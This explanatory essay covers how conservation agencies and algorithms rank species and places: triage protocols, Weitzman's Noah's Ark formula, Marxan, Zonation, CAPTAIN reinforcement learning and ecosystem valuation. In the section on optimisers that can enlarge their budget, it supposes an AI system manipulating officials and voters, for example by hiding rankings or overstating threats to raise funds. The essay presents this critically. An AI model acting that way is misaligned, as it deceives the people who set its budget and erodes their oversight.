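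According to Gilman, the Department of Conservation was managing 22 per cent of New Zealand's threatened species in 2006, often inadequately. By 2018 it was managing more than 500 species to some extent, and 93 were receiving everything they needed to persist for 50 years. The department also kept a separate list of 50 popular species, including the kiwi, so it did not choose species by the protocol alone.

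These figures count species under management, which is a proxy for survival. The Department of Conservation's *The process for setting priorities* measures success by how many species receive management and whether that management is enough to secure them. An optimiser set to maximise only the number of species managed would add the cheapest ones, even if the work did little to help them. Gilman notes that it will take decades to find out whether more management leads to larger populations.

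*A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) explains how the Australian state of New South Wales ranked 368 of its 917 threatened species (312 plants, 47 animals and 9 fungi). The state left out species that nobody knew enough about, needed no active help, ranged too widely for work at particular sites, or lived mostly outside its borders. For each remaining species, experts designed the smallest project that should give it a 95 per cent chance of a viable population in 100 years.

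The experts started from standard estimates of each species' chance of surviving without a project, which were 0.9 for vulnerable species, 0.3 for endangered ones and 0.05 for critically endangered ones. The benefit of a project was therefore 0.90 for a typical critically endangered species and 0.05 for a vulnerable one. The experts also estimated, for each action in a project, whether managers could carry it out, whether it would control the threat, and whether the species would respond.

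Multiplying all these estimates together gave the project's chance of success. This gives projects with many actions low scores, since ten actions that are each 90 per cent likely to work have a combined chance of only 35 per cent. The lowest result was about 1 in 80,000. Multiplying makes sense if every action is essential, but it underrates a project in which one action can make up for the failure of another.

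New South Wales gave every species the same weight, yet the results favoured plants. Only three of the 80 projects in the top band were for animals, when about nine would be expected by chance. The likely reason is cost, which ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23.5 million per project over 50 years. Cheaper projects scored much higher, while neither benefit nor likelihood of success was significantly related to the score.

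| Species funded, in order of rank | Average cost per year (A$) |
|---|---|
| First 100 | 483,000 |
| First 200 | 1.82 million |
| First 300 | 4.94 million |
| All 368 | 9.82 million |

The last 68 species account for about half of the total cost. Each costs around A$72,000 a year, roughly 15 times as much as a species in the first hundred.

Exact ranks are unreliable because so many of the estimates are guesses. When Brazill-Boast and colleagues varied the estimates in 10,500 simulations, the plausible range for a project's rank was 60 places wide on average, so they sorted the projects into five broad bands. Officials don't stop funding a project as soon as its score falls, since stopping early can waste the work already done. An AI system that moved money whenever the scores changed would need a penalty for switching in its objective, or it would keep abandoning half-finished projects.

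### Noah's Ark and the value of being different

The protocol leaves open where the weights come from. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, gives an economist's answer. Noah has limited room and needs a simple rule for deciding which species to take aboard. The rule ranks each species by

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, U is its utility, ΔP is the gain in its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that gain. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) suggests measuring distinctiveness by how far back a species shares an ancestor with its nearest relative. It gives the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats as examples of utility. The protocol's B × S serves the same purpose as ΔP, and its W replaces D + U. New Zealand's version used only distinctiveness and treated all species as equally useful.

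Because the two values are added, either can make up for a lack of the other. If all four species in the example have a D of 1, and tourists' love of the parrot gives it a U of 1 while the others have a U of 0, the parrot has a weight of 2. That is above 1.8, so the best plan drops the orchid and the snail to pay for the parrot. The plan would be the same if the parrot had a D of 2 and a U of 0.

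In Weitzman's model, a species' distinctiveness, D, depends on its relatives. If a close relative dies out, the survivor becomes more distinctive and moves up the list, although nothing about it has changed. D therefore differs from what Rolston meant by the value a species has for its own sake. *What to preserve*, an earlier paper by Weitzman on cranes, defines diversity as "collective dissimilarity" and keeps it separate from beauty, use value and existence value. An optimiser with this objective treats variety as a terminal value and values each species for what it adds to that variety.

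Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, point out that the formula ignores how species affect one another. Suppose a predator has a value of 1.2 and its prey has a value of 1, and protecting either costs the same. The formula puts the predator first. But suppose each point added to the prey's chance of survival adds 0.3 to the predator's, while each point added to the predator's chance takes 0.2 from the prey's. Protecting the prey is then worth 1 + 0.3 × 1.2, or 1.36, and protecting the predator is worth 1.2 − 0.2, or 1.0. (The full calculation divides both figures by the same number, so the order stays the same.)

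The prey comes first partly because it is useful to the predator. A species can therefore have instrumental value for other species as well as for people, but an optimiser can account for this only if its model includes the food web. Cullen mentions a proposal to go further and rank species by what they contribute to a working ecosystem, which would save fewer unusual species and more of those that others depend on.

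### What the ranking takes for granted

When all species have equal weight, the protocol treats their survival as an end, so nobody has to show that the snail is useful. The species still compete for the budget, and a large enough gain for some will outweigh the loss of any other.

People's interests affect the ranking through the cost and the budget. Saving the basin's fish takes 40 units of water, which costs the farmers 80 in profit, so suppose a conservation fund has to pay them 80 in compensation. The fish will certainly survive with the water and die out without it, so B and S are both 1. If the fund has 80 to spend and could save four fish species in other rivers for 20 each, it will save those four unless the basin's fish has a weight above 4. If it saves the four, the farmers take all the water and the wetland dries out.

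If crop prices double, the compensation rises to 160 and the fish's score halves. The wetland itself has no score, and if only common species lived there, it would not appear on the list. If the fund pays for the fish, the wetland gets 40 units, because the project covers only what the fish needs.

*How to Decide Whether to Move Species Threatened by Climate Change* describes an advantage of this kind of ranking, which is that it takes costs into account without putting a monetary value on species. That is true within the calculation, but the designer has left the pricing of species to whoever sets the budget. If a treasury knows that 5 more units would pay for all four species and refuses to spend them, it has turned down an expected gain of 0.40 species, which values a species at less than 12.5 units.

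### The triage controversy

Critics usually use "triage" to mean giving up on some species so that others can have the money, which is harsher than ranking projects. In *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues (2021) accept that agencies must set priorities but reject this kind of triage.

Some conservationists argue that the shortage of money is a political choice. They cite estimates that adequate conservation of species would cost about US$76 billion a year, which is more than three times what the world was spending but less than a thousandth of the world economy. They also argue that very few species are beyond recovery. The Española giant tortoise of the Galápagos was down to 15 animals in 1974 and now numbers more than 1,500. The Lord Howe Island stick insect went from 24 known individuals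 to more than 14,500 in captivity, and the tree *Ramosmania rodriguesii* went from a single plant to hundreds.

These recoveries show that a small population is a poor reason to give up on a species. They don't show how often such rescues work, since Wiedenfeld and colleagues chose them as successes. The protocol also has no rule against small populations. The parrot goes unfunded because its project costs 8 units and has an even chance of failing. A richer world economy doesn't help an official who has 10 units to spend this year. Wiedenfeld and colleagues reply that extinction usually takes years or decades, which leaves time to raise more money, so a ranking can set the order in which species get help without denying help to any of them.

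That reply holds only if the money arrives in time. In the 1970s and 1980s, Gilman writes, biologists in Hawaii reported that several forest birds were close to extinction. No captive breeding followed, and several of those birds are now extinct or probably extinct. During the same period, the US government and its partners caught all 27 remaining California condors and bred them in captivity. By 2018 there were more than 450 condors.

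Wiedenfeld and colleagues also want zero extinction to be an explicit goal of any ranking, because maximising the number of species saved doesn't produce it. In the four-species example, the best plan for 10 units leaves the parrot with nothing. If the designer requires funding for all four species, the problem has no solution with a budget of 10. The goal is more useful if the designer instead looks for the cheapest plan that funds every species. That plan costs 15 units, so the agency knows it needs to ask for 5 more. Wilson, Morales and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, defend triage on similar grounds, because it can show what different budgets would achieve and so help to close the funding gap.

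Buckley (2016) argues in *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* that conservation is a political game in which opponents watch for signs of weakness, and that triage gives them one. In his view, even mining and logging companies can't currently say in public that an extinction doesn't matter. Once a respected conservationist accepts one extinction, developers can ask why they should not cause another. Buckley thinks the resulting loss of money and legal protection far outweighs anything gained by spending the current budget more efficiently.

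He does not measure either effect, and the experience of New South Wales is some evidence against him. After the state published its ranking, the government committed A$100 million to the programme over five years. Officials told Gilman that the costed plans had helped them get the money. That is A$20 million a year, about twice the average annual cost of all 368 projects, although it also had to cover species outside the ranking. The agency planned full projects for more than 300 species between 2017 and 2021, compared with 49 under the previous programme. So the ranking may have helped end much of the funding shortage that had made it necessary. But this is one case, and Brazill-Boast and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agency, acknowledge that the extra money makes it hard to tell what the ranking itself achieved.

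The effect of ranking species may depend on who is in power. Stuart Pimm, a conservation biologist quoted by Gilman, warns that a government hostile to conservation could use a ranking to present political decisions as scientific. An agency could drop a species because its recovery is controversial and then cite its low score as the reason.

*Ethics of Conservation Triage* (Wilson and Law, 2016) focuses more on the moral choices inside the calculation. Decision theory can be used to find the plan that best meets an objective, but not to choose the objective. Wilson and Law name three principles a fair system might balance: equality, utility and need. The protocol with equal weights gives each species the same value and maximises the total, so it mostly reflects utility. A system based on need would start with the worst-off species, even if helping it cost more.

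A tool that researchers developed for the US Fish and Wildlife Service can rank species differently depending on which goal the agency chooses. According to Leah Gerber, who helped to lead the work, it might put expensive, critically endangered species first if the agency wanted to prevent as many extinctions as possible. If the agency wanted as many species as possible to recover over a long period, the tool might favour species that are more abundant and cheaper to help. New South Wales made similar choices when it gave all species equal weight and set its target at 95 per cent over 100 years.

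Wilson and Law also compare conservation with hospitals. Emergency triage typically determines how long patients wait, and patients who cannot recover still receive palliative care. In conservation, a low rank can mean no help. Wilson and Law suggest that captive breeding or stored seed could serve as palliative care for species that have little chance in the wild. In the example, the best plan leaves 3 units unspent, which the agency could use to keep some parrots in captivity.

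The best argument for ranking species is how money is spent without it. Brazill-Boast and colleagues conclude that "the alternative to strategic prioritisation is non-strategic prioritisation". Gilman reports that in 2016 nearly half of the US government's $1.4 billion of spending on endangered species went to ten species, seven of them fish. Much of that money pays for work that the law requires when federal projects such as dams harm fish. Between 1998 and 2012, about 80 per cent of listed species shared 5 per cent of the money, though nobody had drawn up a list of species to abandon.

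That rebuts the view that an agency can avoid choosing, but Buckley could still say that quiet neglect does less political damage than a published list. It also doesn't settle what the objective should be. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, call the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in preserving biodiversity, and an agency that ranks species at least has to write its objective down.

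### When the optimiser can enlarge the budget

So far the budget has been a fixed limit, but an AI system might be able to change it by cutting costs, raising donations or persuading a treasury to pay more.

Cutting costs is the simplest case. If the system finds a way to protect the parrot for 3 units instead of 8, the four projects together cost 10 and the agency can fund them all.

Fundraising changes which species are worth funding. Suppose the parrot's popularity brings its project 5 units in donations. The project's net cost is then 3, and a budget of 10 again covers all four species. The original ranking put the parrot last because it left out these donations. Wilson and colleagues make the same point about flagship species, popular animals such as pandas and tigers that can draw money away from other species but can also raise money for them.

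Recent funding in New Zealand has followed popularity in this way. The Department of Conservation's *International investment in New Zealand nature* (2026) announced that the kākāpō, a flightless parrot, was among the species chosen by a philanthropic project that has pledged $200 million to recover critically endangered species around the world. The department argues that work for the kākāpō helps every native species living alongside it. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) describes NZ$14.1 million from a levy on international visitors, partly for four national parks that are among the country's most popular visitor sites. Such money adds to the budget but does little for unpopular species in places nobody visits, so an optimiser should count it only towards the species and places it can help.

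Taking money from a general treasury is more dangerous, because the same money could pay for hospitals or schools. A fixed budget protects everything the objective leaves out. If the objective counts only species and the optimiser can raise its own budget, it would spend any amount for a slightly better chance of saving the parrot.

The designer would then have to put a monetary value on a species, which the ranking did not require. Dividing each project's cost by its expected gain gives the lowest value per species at which the project is worth funding: about 3.1 for the orchid, 3.7 for the frog, 10 for the snail and 20 for the parrot. If the designer values each species at 15, the optimiser funds all but the parrot, at a total cost of 7 units. At 25, it funds all four, at a total cost of 15.

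An optimiser that can influence the treasury also has a reason to manage what officials and voters hear. It might hide the ranking if its model of politics matched Buckley's, or publish it if it had learned from New South Wales. It could also overstate the danger to a popular animal if that brought in more money. An agency can avoid this by letting people set the budget. The optimiser reports that 10 units will fund three species and 15 will fund all four, along with each project's chance of failure, and elected officials decide whether to provide the other 5.

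## Choosing places to protect, with set targets and with machine learning

Ranking species means treating each one as a separate project. But one patch of forest can shelter hundreds of species, and the next patch may shelter mostly the same ones. How much a place adds to a conservation plan therefore depends on which places are already in it.

Planners usually state this problem in one of two ways, which WetlandInfo, a Queensland government website, calls "minimum-set" and "maximal coverage". In the minimum-set form, the planner sets a target for every species or habitat and looks for the cheapest group of sites that meets all the targets. In the maximal-coverage form, the planner looks for the group of sites with the most conservation value within a fixed budget.

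### Five sites and two plans

Suppose the river basin has five wild sites left. The cost of a site is the profit farmers lose if the planner protects it. The wetland costs 80, because farmers lose that much when it keeps the 40 units of water its fish need.

| Site | Cost | Woodland (km²) | Grassland (km²) | Marsh (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
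| D | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wetland | 80 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A minimum-set planner might require 30 per cent of each habitat. Site D alone meets the woodland and grassland targets at a cost of 30, while A and C together would cost 40. The plan must also include the wetland because it is the only site with marsh, which brings the total cost to 110.

Another planner has the same 110 to spend but wants the most value, and counts each habitat's protected share equally, so protecting all of one habitat is worth 1. Sites A, B, C and D cost exactly 110 and contain all the woodland and grassland, so they are worth 2. The best affordable plan that includes the wetland adds only site D and is worth 1.6.

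| | Targets at least cost | Most value for 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | D and the wetland | A, B, C and D |
| Woodland protected | 30% | 100% |
| Grassland protected | 30% | 100% |
| Marsh protected | 100% | 0% |
| The fish | survives | dies out |

The second planner would include the wetland only if marsh counted for more than 1.4 times as much as each of the other habitats. The first planner never compares the marsh with what else the money could buy, so an expensive rare habitat is safer with a target. But protection beyond the target counts for nothing, so even with a budget of 190, enough to protect all five sites, the first planner would choose only two.

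### Marxan

The most widely used program for planning reserves, Marxan, takes the minimum-set approach. Ian Ball developed it from his doctoral work, which Hugh Possingham supervised, and planners used it to rezone Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2003 and 2004. Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020), in *Marxan User Manual*, state its problem in a form that simplifies to this:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + b × boundary

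subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every feature j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes site i and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the cost of that site. A feature is anything with a target, such as a species or a habitat. The amount of feature j at site i is rᵢⱼ, and Tⱼ is the target for that feature. The boundary is the total length of the reserves' edges, and a larger b shifts the plan towards a few compact reserves rather than many scattered ones.

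Even 100 sites allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ plans, far too many to check. Marxan usually searches by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan. At first it accepts some changes that make the plan worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. Marxan produces several good plans for people to discuss, but doesn't prove that any is the best.

The targets look like limits, but the program doesn't treat them as absolute while it searches. It turns them into penalties and looks for the plan with the lowest score:

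score = cost + b × boundary + Σⱼ Fⱼ × Kⱼ × (share of target j missed)

Kⱼ is the cost of meeting target j, and Fⱼ is a penalty factor that the planner chooses. In the basin, K for the marsh is 80. With a factor of 0.5, leaving out the wetland saves 80 and adds a penalty of 40, so Marxan leaves it out. With a factor of 2, the penalty is 160 and the wetland stays in. It would stay in even if its cost doubled, because K would double too. The penalty factor therefore determines whether the marsh's target works as a limit or can be traded off against cost, and readers of the published plan may never see that factor.

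### Zonation

Zonation, a program from the University of Helsinki, needs no targets. As Moilanen, Lehtinen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Novel methods for spatial prioritization with applications in conservation, land use planning*, the traditional version starts with the whole landscape, removes the site whose loss would matter least, recalculates, and repeats until no sites are left. The sites that last longest have the highest priority. A planner can protect sites from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out. A newer algorithm produces almost the same ranking much faster and can handle maps with billions of cells.

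One of the program's rules measures the loss of a site by adding up the share of each remaining habitat that would be lost with it. As a habitat shrinks, each remaining piece counts for more. If the planner ignores costs, this rule removes A and C from the basin first, then D, then the wetland, and B last, so the wetland ranks second out of five.

If the program divides each loss by the cost of the site, the wetland ranks last. Losing it would remove all the marsh, a loss of 1, but that is only 0.0125 per unit of cost, compared with 0.015 for A and C and 0.02 for B and D. The four remaining sites are those in the 110-unit plan, under which the fish die out.

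Zonation also has a "core-area" rule, which judges a site only by the feature that would lose most from its removal. In a test on Australian data, Moilanen and colleagues found that this rule protected the worst-off species better than the rules with the best average coverage did. The core-area rule helps the basin's marsh only slightly. With costs included, the program removes B or D first and the marsh second, so the fish still dies out. A planner who wants to save the fish has to give the marsh more weight or leave its cost out of the ranking.

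These choices also matter to governments. The Finnish Environment Institute's (Syke) page *Zonation* describes the program's use in preparing Finland's regional biodiversity action plans.

### CAPTAIN

Marxan and Zonation usually plan from a single snapshot of the data, although wildlife, climate and land use keep changing. CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence) instead uses *reinforcement learning*. A program called an agent takes actions in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. *Dynamic minimum set problem for reserve design* shows that Marxan's score, multiplied by −1, can serve as a reward.

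Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, built a simulated landscape that can hold millions of individual plants or animals, which die, reproduce and spread while human disturbance and climate change increase. For each unit of land, an AI agent observes how many species are not yet protected elsewhere, how many are rare, and what the unit costs compared with the remaining budget. With more detailed surveys, it can also observe population sizes. The agent isn't given each species' sensitivity to disturbance, but it can learn something about this from changes in abundance.

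A neural network uses these observations to assign each unit a probability, and the trained agent protects the unit with the highest probability. Protection reduces disturbance there to a low level, but the climate keeps changing. To train the network, the program makes random changes to copies of it, runs a complete simulation with each copy, and adjusts the network towards the copies that earned the most reward.

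With full surveys at every step, the agent saved an average of 26 per cent more species than random choices did. The gain was almost as large, at 24.9 per cent, when the surveys at each step recorded only which species were present, with errors typical of volunteers' work. A single perfect survey at the start was less useful to the agent than these repeated, imperfect ones, with a gain of only 20 per cent.

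Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN's choices led to fewer species losses in 64 per cent of 250 simulations, and losses were 9.2 per cent lower on average. When both added one protected area at a time and CAPTAIN received new surveys at every step, its choices led to fewer losses in 77.2 per cent of simulations, and losses were 18.5 per cent lower.

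They then used data on 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar, mapped across 22,394 units. The budget was enough to protect at most 10 per cent of the units, and the target was to protect 10 per cent of each species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for all species in 68 per cent of runs, while Marxan did so in at most 2 per cent.

The gap in that last test is partly due to the scoring, which counts a plan as a failure if it misses the target for even one of the 1,517 tree species. The difference is smaller for the typical species, which had 22 per cent of its range protected under CAPTAIN and 14 per cent under Marxan. Marxan also had to work within a fixed budget, although its default task is to find the cheapest plan that meets the targets. And in the simulated tests, CAPTAIN had trained in worlds made by the same simulator. The results are good evidence that a learning agent can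 use a limited budget well, but they don't show that it would beat Marxan at Marxan's usual task.

### Protecting the sea in smaller steps

*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version of CAPTAIN to 583 marine species around New Zealand. The agent could protect 17,000 of the map's 400,000 cells. It observed each cell's suitability for each species, now and in one future climate, along with the cost of protection, sea temperature and likely disturbance. It also had information on each species' extinction risk, sensitivity to disturbance, growth rate and ability to spread.

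The original CAPTAIN algorithm scores a complete run by its final result, so it can't identify which decisions helped. Quintero Ossa and colleagues replaced it with PPO, an algorithm that estimates how much each decision contributed. They also tested a version of PPO that predicts the whole range of possible results as well as the average. The table shows how many species ended up in each of the four higher risk categories.

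| Plan | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original algorithm, 1,000 cells per step | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Original algorithm, 50 cells per step | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO, 50 cells per step | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO predicting a range of results | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, trained on the worst quarter of runs | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

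Most of PPO's apparent advantage over the original algorithm came from its smaller steps. PPO selected 50 cells at a time and left no species Endangered, while the original algorithm selected 1,000 at a time and left four. When Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained the original algorithm with steps of 50, it also left no species Endangered, and it left fewer species Vulnerable than PPO did.

A likely reason is that the agent scores each cell separately and takes those with the highest scores, so 1,000 cells chosen together may include many that protect the same species. If it chooses only 50 at a time, it can reassess the map and pick cells for species it has missed. PPO's main advantage was speed. With the same step size, it trained in about 19 hours, compared with about 58 for the original algorithm.

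The last row of the table shows a version of the agent trained to guard against bad outcomes. An agent trained to do well on average may do very badly in an unlucky future, so this version learned only from the quarter of runs with the worst ecological results. It left two species Endangered, while the version that learned from all its runs left none. It had fewer species in the two milder categories, but the comparison is less clear because this version was also given twice as many runs per update.

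The method could do little here because the worst runs were hardly worse than the rest. Every run used the same climate scenario, and the random disturbances were too mild to move any species into a different risk category. Each trained agent got identical counts in all ten test runs. Learning from the worst quarter could still help in a simulation that included several possible climates or severe marine heatwaves.

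All these counts come from the simulation. The model projects the fall from 60 Critically Endangered species to five or six using its own habitat maps, and its steps don't correspond to years. The disturbances are computer-generated patterns, not the output of a climate model. Each row comes from a single training run, so a difference of one or two species may be due to chance.

### What each reward values

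Marxan minimises cost, usually the burden on farmers, fishers and other users, while meeting set targets for species. CAPTAIN, with its usual reward, maximises the number of species that survive, and its budget accounts for the burden on people. Marxan therefore stops once it has met the targets, while CAPTAIN keeps trying to save more species until the budget runs out. In terms of agents' goals, CAPTAIN treats species as ends and Marxan does not, though a planner who cares about species for their own sake could use either.

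Marxan's targets can also cover human use. Serra-Sogas and colleagues mention spiritual sites and fishing areas as possible features. In *Incorporation of human–wildlife interactions in ecosystem‐based management*, a study of endangered guitarfish, two of the scenarios require including 50 per cent of the areas people use for recreation as well as 30 or 50 per cent of the fish's habitat.

The results of the 2022 version of CAPTAIN depended heavily on the reward. When every species had the same value, the agent chose areas to prevent as many extinctions as possible. When species were valued commercially, for example by the price of their timber, it lost more species to save a few expensive ones, and species losses were only 10.9 per cent lower than with random choices. When the reward was the area protected, the agent chose the cheapest cells and protected 27.6 per cent more of them than the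 random policy, but lost 13.6 per cent more species. Governments often set targets for protected area, and an optimiser rewarded only for meeting such a target could lose more species than random selection would.

For the New Zealand study, the researchers gave PPO a new reward. It compares the ecological value of the cells the agent has just chosen with the average value of the cells still available, so random choices score about zero. Habitat for the most endangered species dominates this reward. A separate limit enforces the budget of 17,000 cells. The original reward penalised cost, but the new one, as Quintero Ossa and colleagues describe it, has no term for cost, so the agent gains nothing by choosing an empty stretch of sea over a fishing ground of equal ecological value.

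Another recent version of CAPTAIN chooses land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, define its reward as

R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The carbon term measures how much lost carbon the land has recovered, and the budget term rewards low costs. The biodiversity term depends on how much of each species' population lives on restored land, with weights of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 for the five levels of extinction risk. Restoring land that holds 30 per cent of a Critically Endangered species' population therefore adds 0.1587, compared with 0.0025 for a species of Least Concern.

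In simulations with 500 species, an agent rewarded only for carbon and low cost improved the status of about 150 species. When the researchers moved a fifth of carbon's weight to biodiversity, the number rose to at least 354. This small weight probably had a large effect because many sites could store similar amounts of carbon while supporting different species. But in the river basin, a small weight on wetland water achieves almost nothing, because every unit of water has to come from the farms.

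The researchers also tested this agent on data for more than 3,700 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest. The test represents farmers through the value of their crops, which makes up a third of the estimated cost of restoring a cell. The carbon-only agent left 42 to 55 species with no restored habitat. Giving carbon and biodiversity equal weight reduced this to between 3 and 16 species but captured roughly a fifth less carbon. These results are also simulated, and the model assumes that all disturbance disappears as soon as restoration begins.

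A reward can also contain a value judgement that its designers may not have intended. *Ranked Prioritization of Groups in Combinatorial Bandit Allocation* (Xu, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia to plan ranger patrols. The researchers noticed that rangers sent wherever they would find the most snares mainly help common animals, such as wild pigs, and neglect endangered elephants. So they added a term to the reward that subtracts the benefit to less vulnerable animals from the benefit to more vulnerable ones.

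Suppose elephants and pigs are the only animals, and one location has half of the park's pigs but no elephants. If finding snares has a weight of 0.3 and the new term 0.7, each unit of success there is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.05, so the planner sends no rangers there, however many snares it has. Because the new term subtracts the pigs' share from the elephants' share, saving a pig can lower a plan's score even when it doesn't harm the elephants.

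### Ecosystems as habitat, and fish as yield

None of CAPTAIN's rewards above gives an ecosystem a value of its own. Under them, a marsh matters only because species live there or because its plants store carbon. If the basin's fish were living safely elsewhere, an agent rewarded only for species would earn much less reward for protecting the marsh. Marxan and Zonation can treat the marsh itself as a feature, with its own target or weight, so it would still count without the fish. But they would count only its area, whether native fish or invasive carp lived there.

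*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) values ecosystems for the services they provide to people. Its agent changes the mix of forest, wetland, rangeland and other land uses on a grid. The agent's reward is the total value of those services, so whether a wetland gains or loses area depends on how much its services are worth.

Fishing offers the clearest contrast with saving species for their own sake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to set fishing quotas in a simulation. Each year the agent observes the size of the fish stock and decides how much the fleet may catch. Its reward is the total catch over time, with later catches counting for less if the designer discounts the future. Fish left in the water add nothing to the reward directly and are valuable only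 because they produce more fish to catch.

The best policy in this simulation is to stop fishing whenever the stock falls below 0.5, half of what the sea can support, and to catch everything above that level. The agent wasn't given the formula for the stock's growth, but it learned a policy that earned almost exactly as much and left slightly more fish in the water. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then applied the agent to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. It would have set lower quotas than the actual catches and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered, but an agent rewarded only for catch would have protected them better than the real fishery did.

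That protection covers only the fish the agent is rewarded for catching. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), the agent sets quotas from imperfect measurements of the stock's total weight and the average weight of a fish. It receives no information about seabirds or the seabed, so it can't respond if fishing harms them.

The stock itself is safe only if it grows fast enough. Suppose a stock of size S, as a share of the most the sea can support, grows by rS(1 − S) a year, and that the last fish costs no more to catch than the first. If the designer discounts future catches at a rate of d a year, the best stock to leave in the water is

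S = ½ × (1 − d/r)

With no discounting, this gives 0.5, the same level as in the simulation. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a fish whose r is 0.5, it gives 0.45. But if the fish grows slowly and r is only 0.04, it falls below zero, and the agent earns the most by catching every fish in the first year.

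## Pricing what ecosystems do for people

A designer can reward a fishing agent for its catch because fish have a market price, but most of what an ecosystem does has no market price. No one charges a town when a marsh cleans its water, so an optimiser that adds up income and costs leaves out this benefit until someone estimates its value.

*Natural capital* means ecosystems and natural resources regarded as a stock that yields services over time. Natural capital valuation puts prices on those services. Bateman and Mace, in *The natural capital framework for sustainably efficient and equitable decision making*, call the concept "fundamentally an anthropocentric framing". Under this method, a wetland's value is instrumental because it depends on what the wetland does for people.

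### From a marsh to a price

A valuation starts with a description of the ecosystem. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024) sets out an international standard for ecosystem accounts, in which the description covers the ecosystem's extent, usually measured as an area, and its condition, including its water chemistry and the species living in it.

Next, the analyst models how a change in the ecosystem would change its services. For example, if the basin's farms take another 10 units of water, the analyst estimates how much less dirt the marsh will filter and how much higher the next flood will rise. This step is often weak. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a survey of nearly 400 studies of water and ecosystem services, most of which did not establish a link between the state of the environment and human welfare.

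The analyst then puts a monetary value on the change and adds it to a cost-benefit analysis or a set of accounts. Bateman and Mace would also check whether a plan depletes the stock of natural assets, and who gains and loses from it.

Suppose analysts do all this for the basin's wetland and arrive at these invented figures.

| What the wetland does | How analysts value it | Value per unit of wetland water |
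|---|---|---|
| Cleans the town's water | Avoided cost | 1.2 |
| Holds back floods | Avoided cost | 1.0 |
| Supports carp that people catch and sell | Market price | 0.5 |
| Attracts visitors | Travel cost | 0.3 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

Market prices are the simplest evidence, but they include more than the ecosystem's contribution. The price of a carp also covers the boat and the day's work needed to sell it, so the analysts subtract those costs first. Prices can also mislead about what a loss would cost. According to one estimate discussed in Issues in Science and Technology, a southeastern blueberry bee pollinates $20 worth of blueberries in her lifetime. Her death would probably cost the grower almost nothing, because other bees would visit the same flowers.

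The avoided-cost method values an ecosystem by what people would have to spend if it stopped working. The best-known case is New York City's water supply. In 1998 the economists Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal reported that the city would spend $1 billion to $1.5 billion protecting the land its water comes from, instead of $6 billion to $8 billion on a filtration plant. The saving measures the value of the land's filtering only if the city would otherwise have built the plant, and the saving would be smaller if the plant were cheaper.

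Analysts can use travel costs to estimate what visitors would pay for a place that charges little or nothing. People who live further away spend more money and time getting there, and fewer of them come. Analysts can infer from that pattern how many people would still visit at each price. Liam Carr and Robert Mendelsohn used this method in 2003 to value recreation on the Great Barrier Reef at between $700 million and $1.6 billion a year. The range is wide partly because it is hard to decide what a trip from another continent costs. The method also leaves out people who care about the reef but never go there.

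To include those people, economists use *stated preference* surveys, which ask what respondents would pay. *The effects of spatial framing and attribute range*, by Uggeldahl, Lundhede and colleagues, used a Danish survey to estimate that an average household would pay about 56 kroner (€7.60) a year for each point a distant area gained on a biodiversity index. When the survey described the same improvement differently, the estimate was about 3 kroner.

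### Marginal value and total value

An optimiser that decides where to send the next unit of water needs that unit's value in each place. This is its *marginal value*, which can differ greatly from the average. If the basin's farms use all 100 units of water, they earn 500, an average of 5 per unit, but the last unit earns almost nothing. Moving that unit to the wetland, where it is worth 3, is a clear gain. A designer who compared the wetland's 3 with the farms' average of 5 would miss this gain and send all the water to the farms.

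This difference caused problems for the most famous valuation of nature. In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997), Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues collected estimates from more than 100 studies. They worked out an average value per hectare for 17 services in 16 kinds of environment, multiplied each value by the area of that environment, and added up the results. The total was $33 trillion a year, within a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion, at a time when the world's gross national product was about $18 trillion.

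Wetlands came to $14,785 per hectare a year, and their 330 million hectares accounted for $4.9 trillion of the total. About 85 per cent of the value per hectare came from treating waste, supplying water and buffering storms and floods. Habitat for species made up $304, or 2 per cent.

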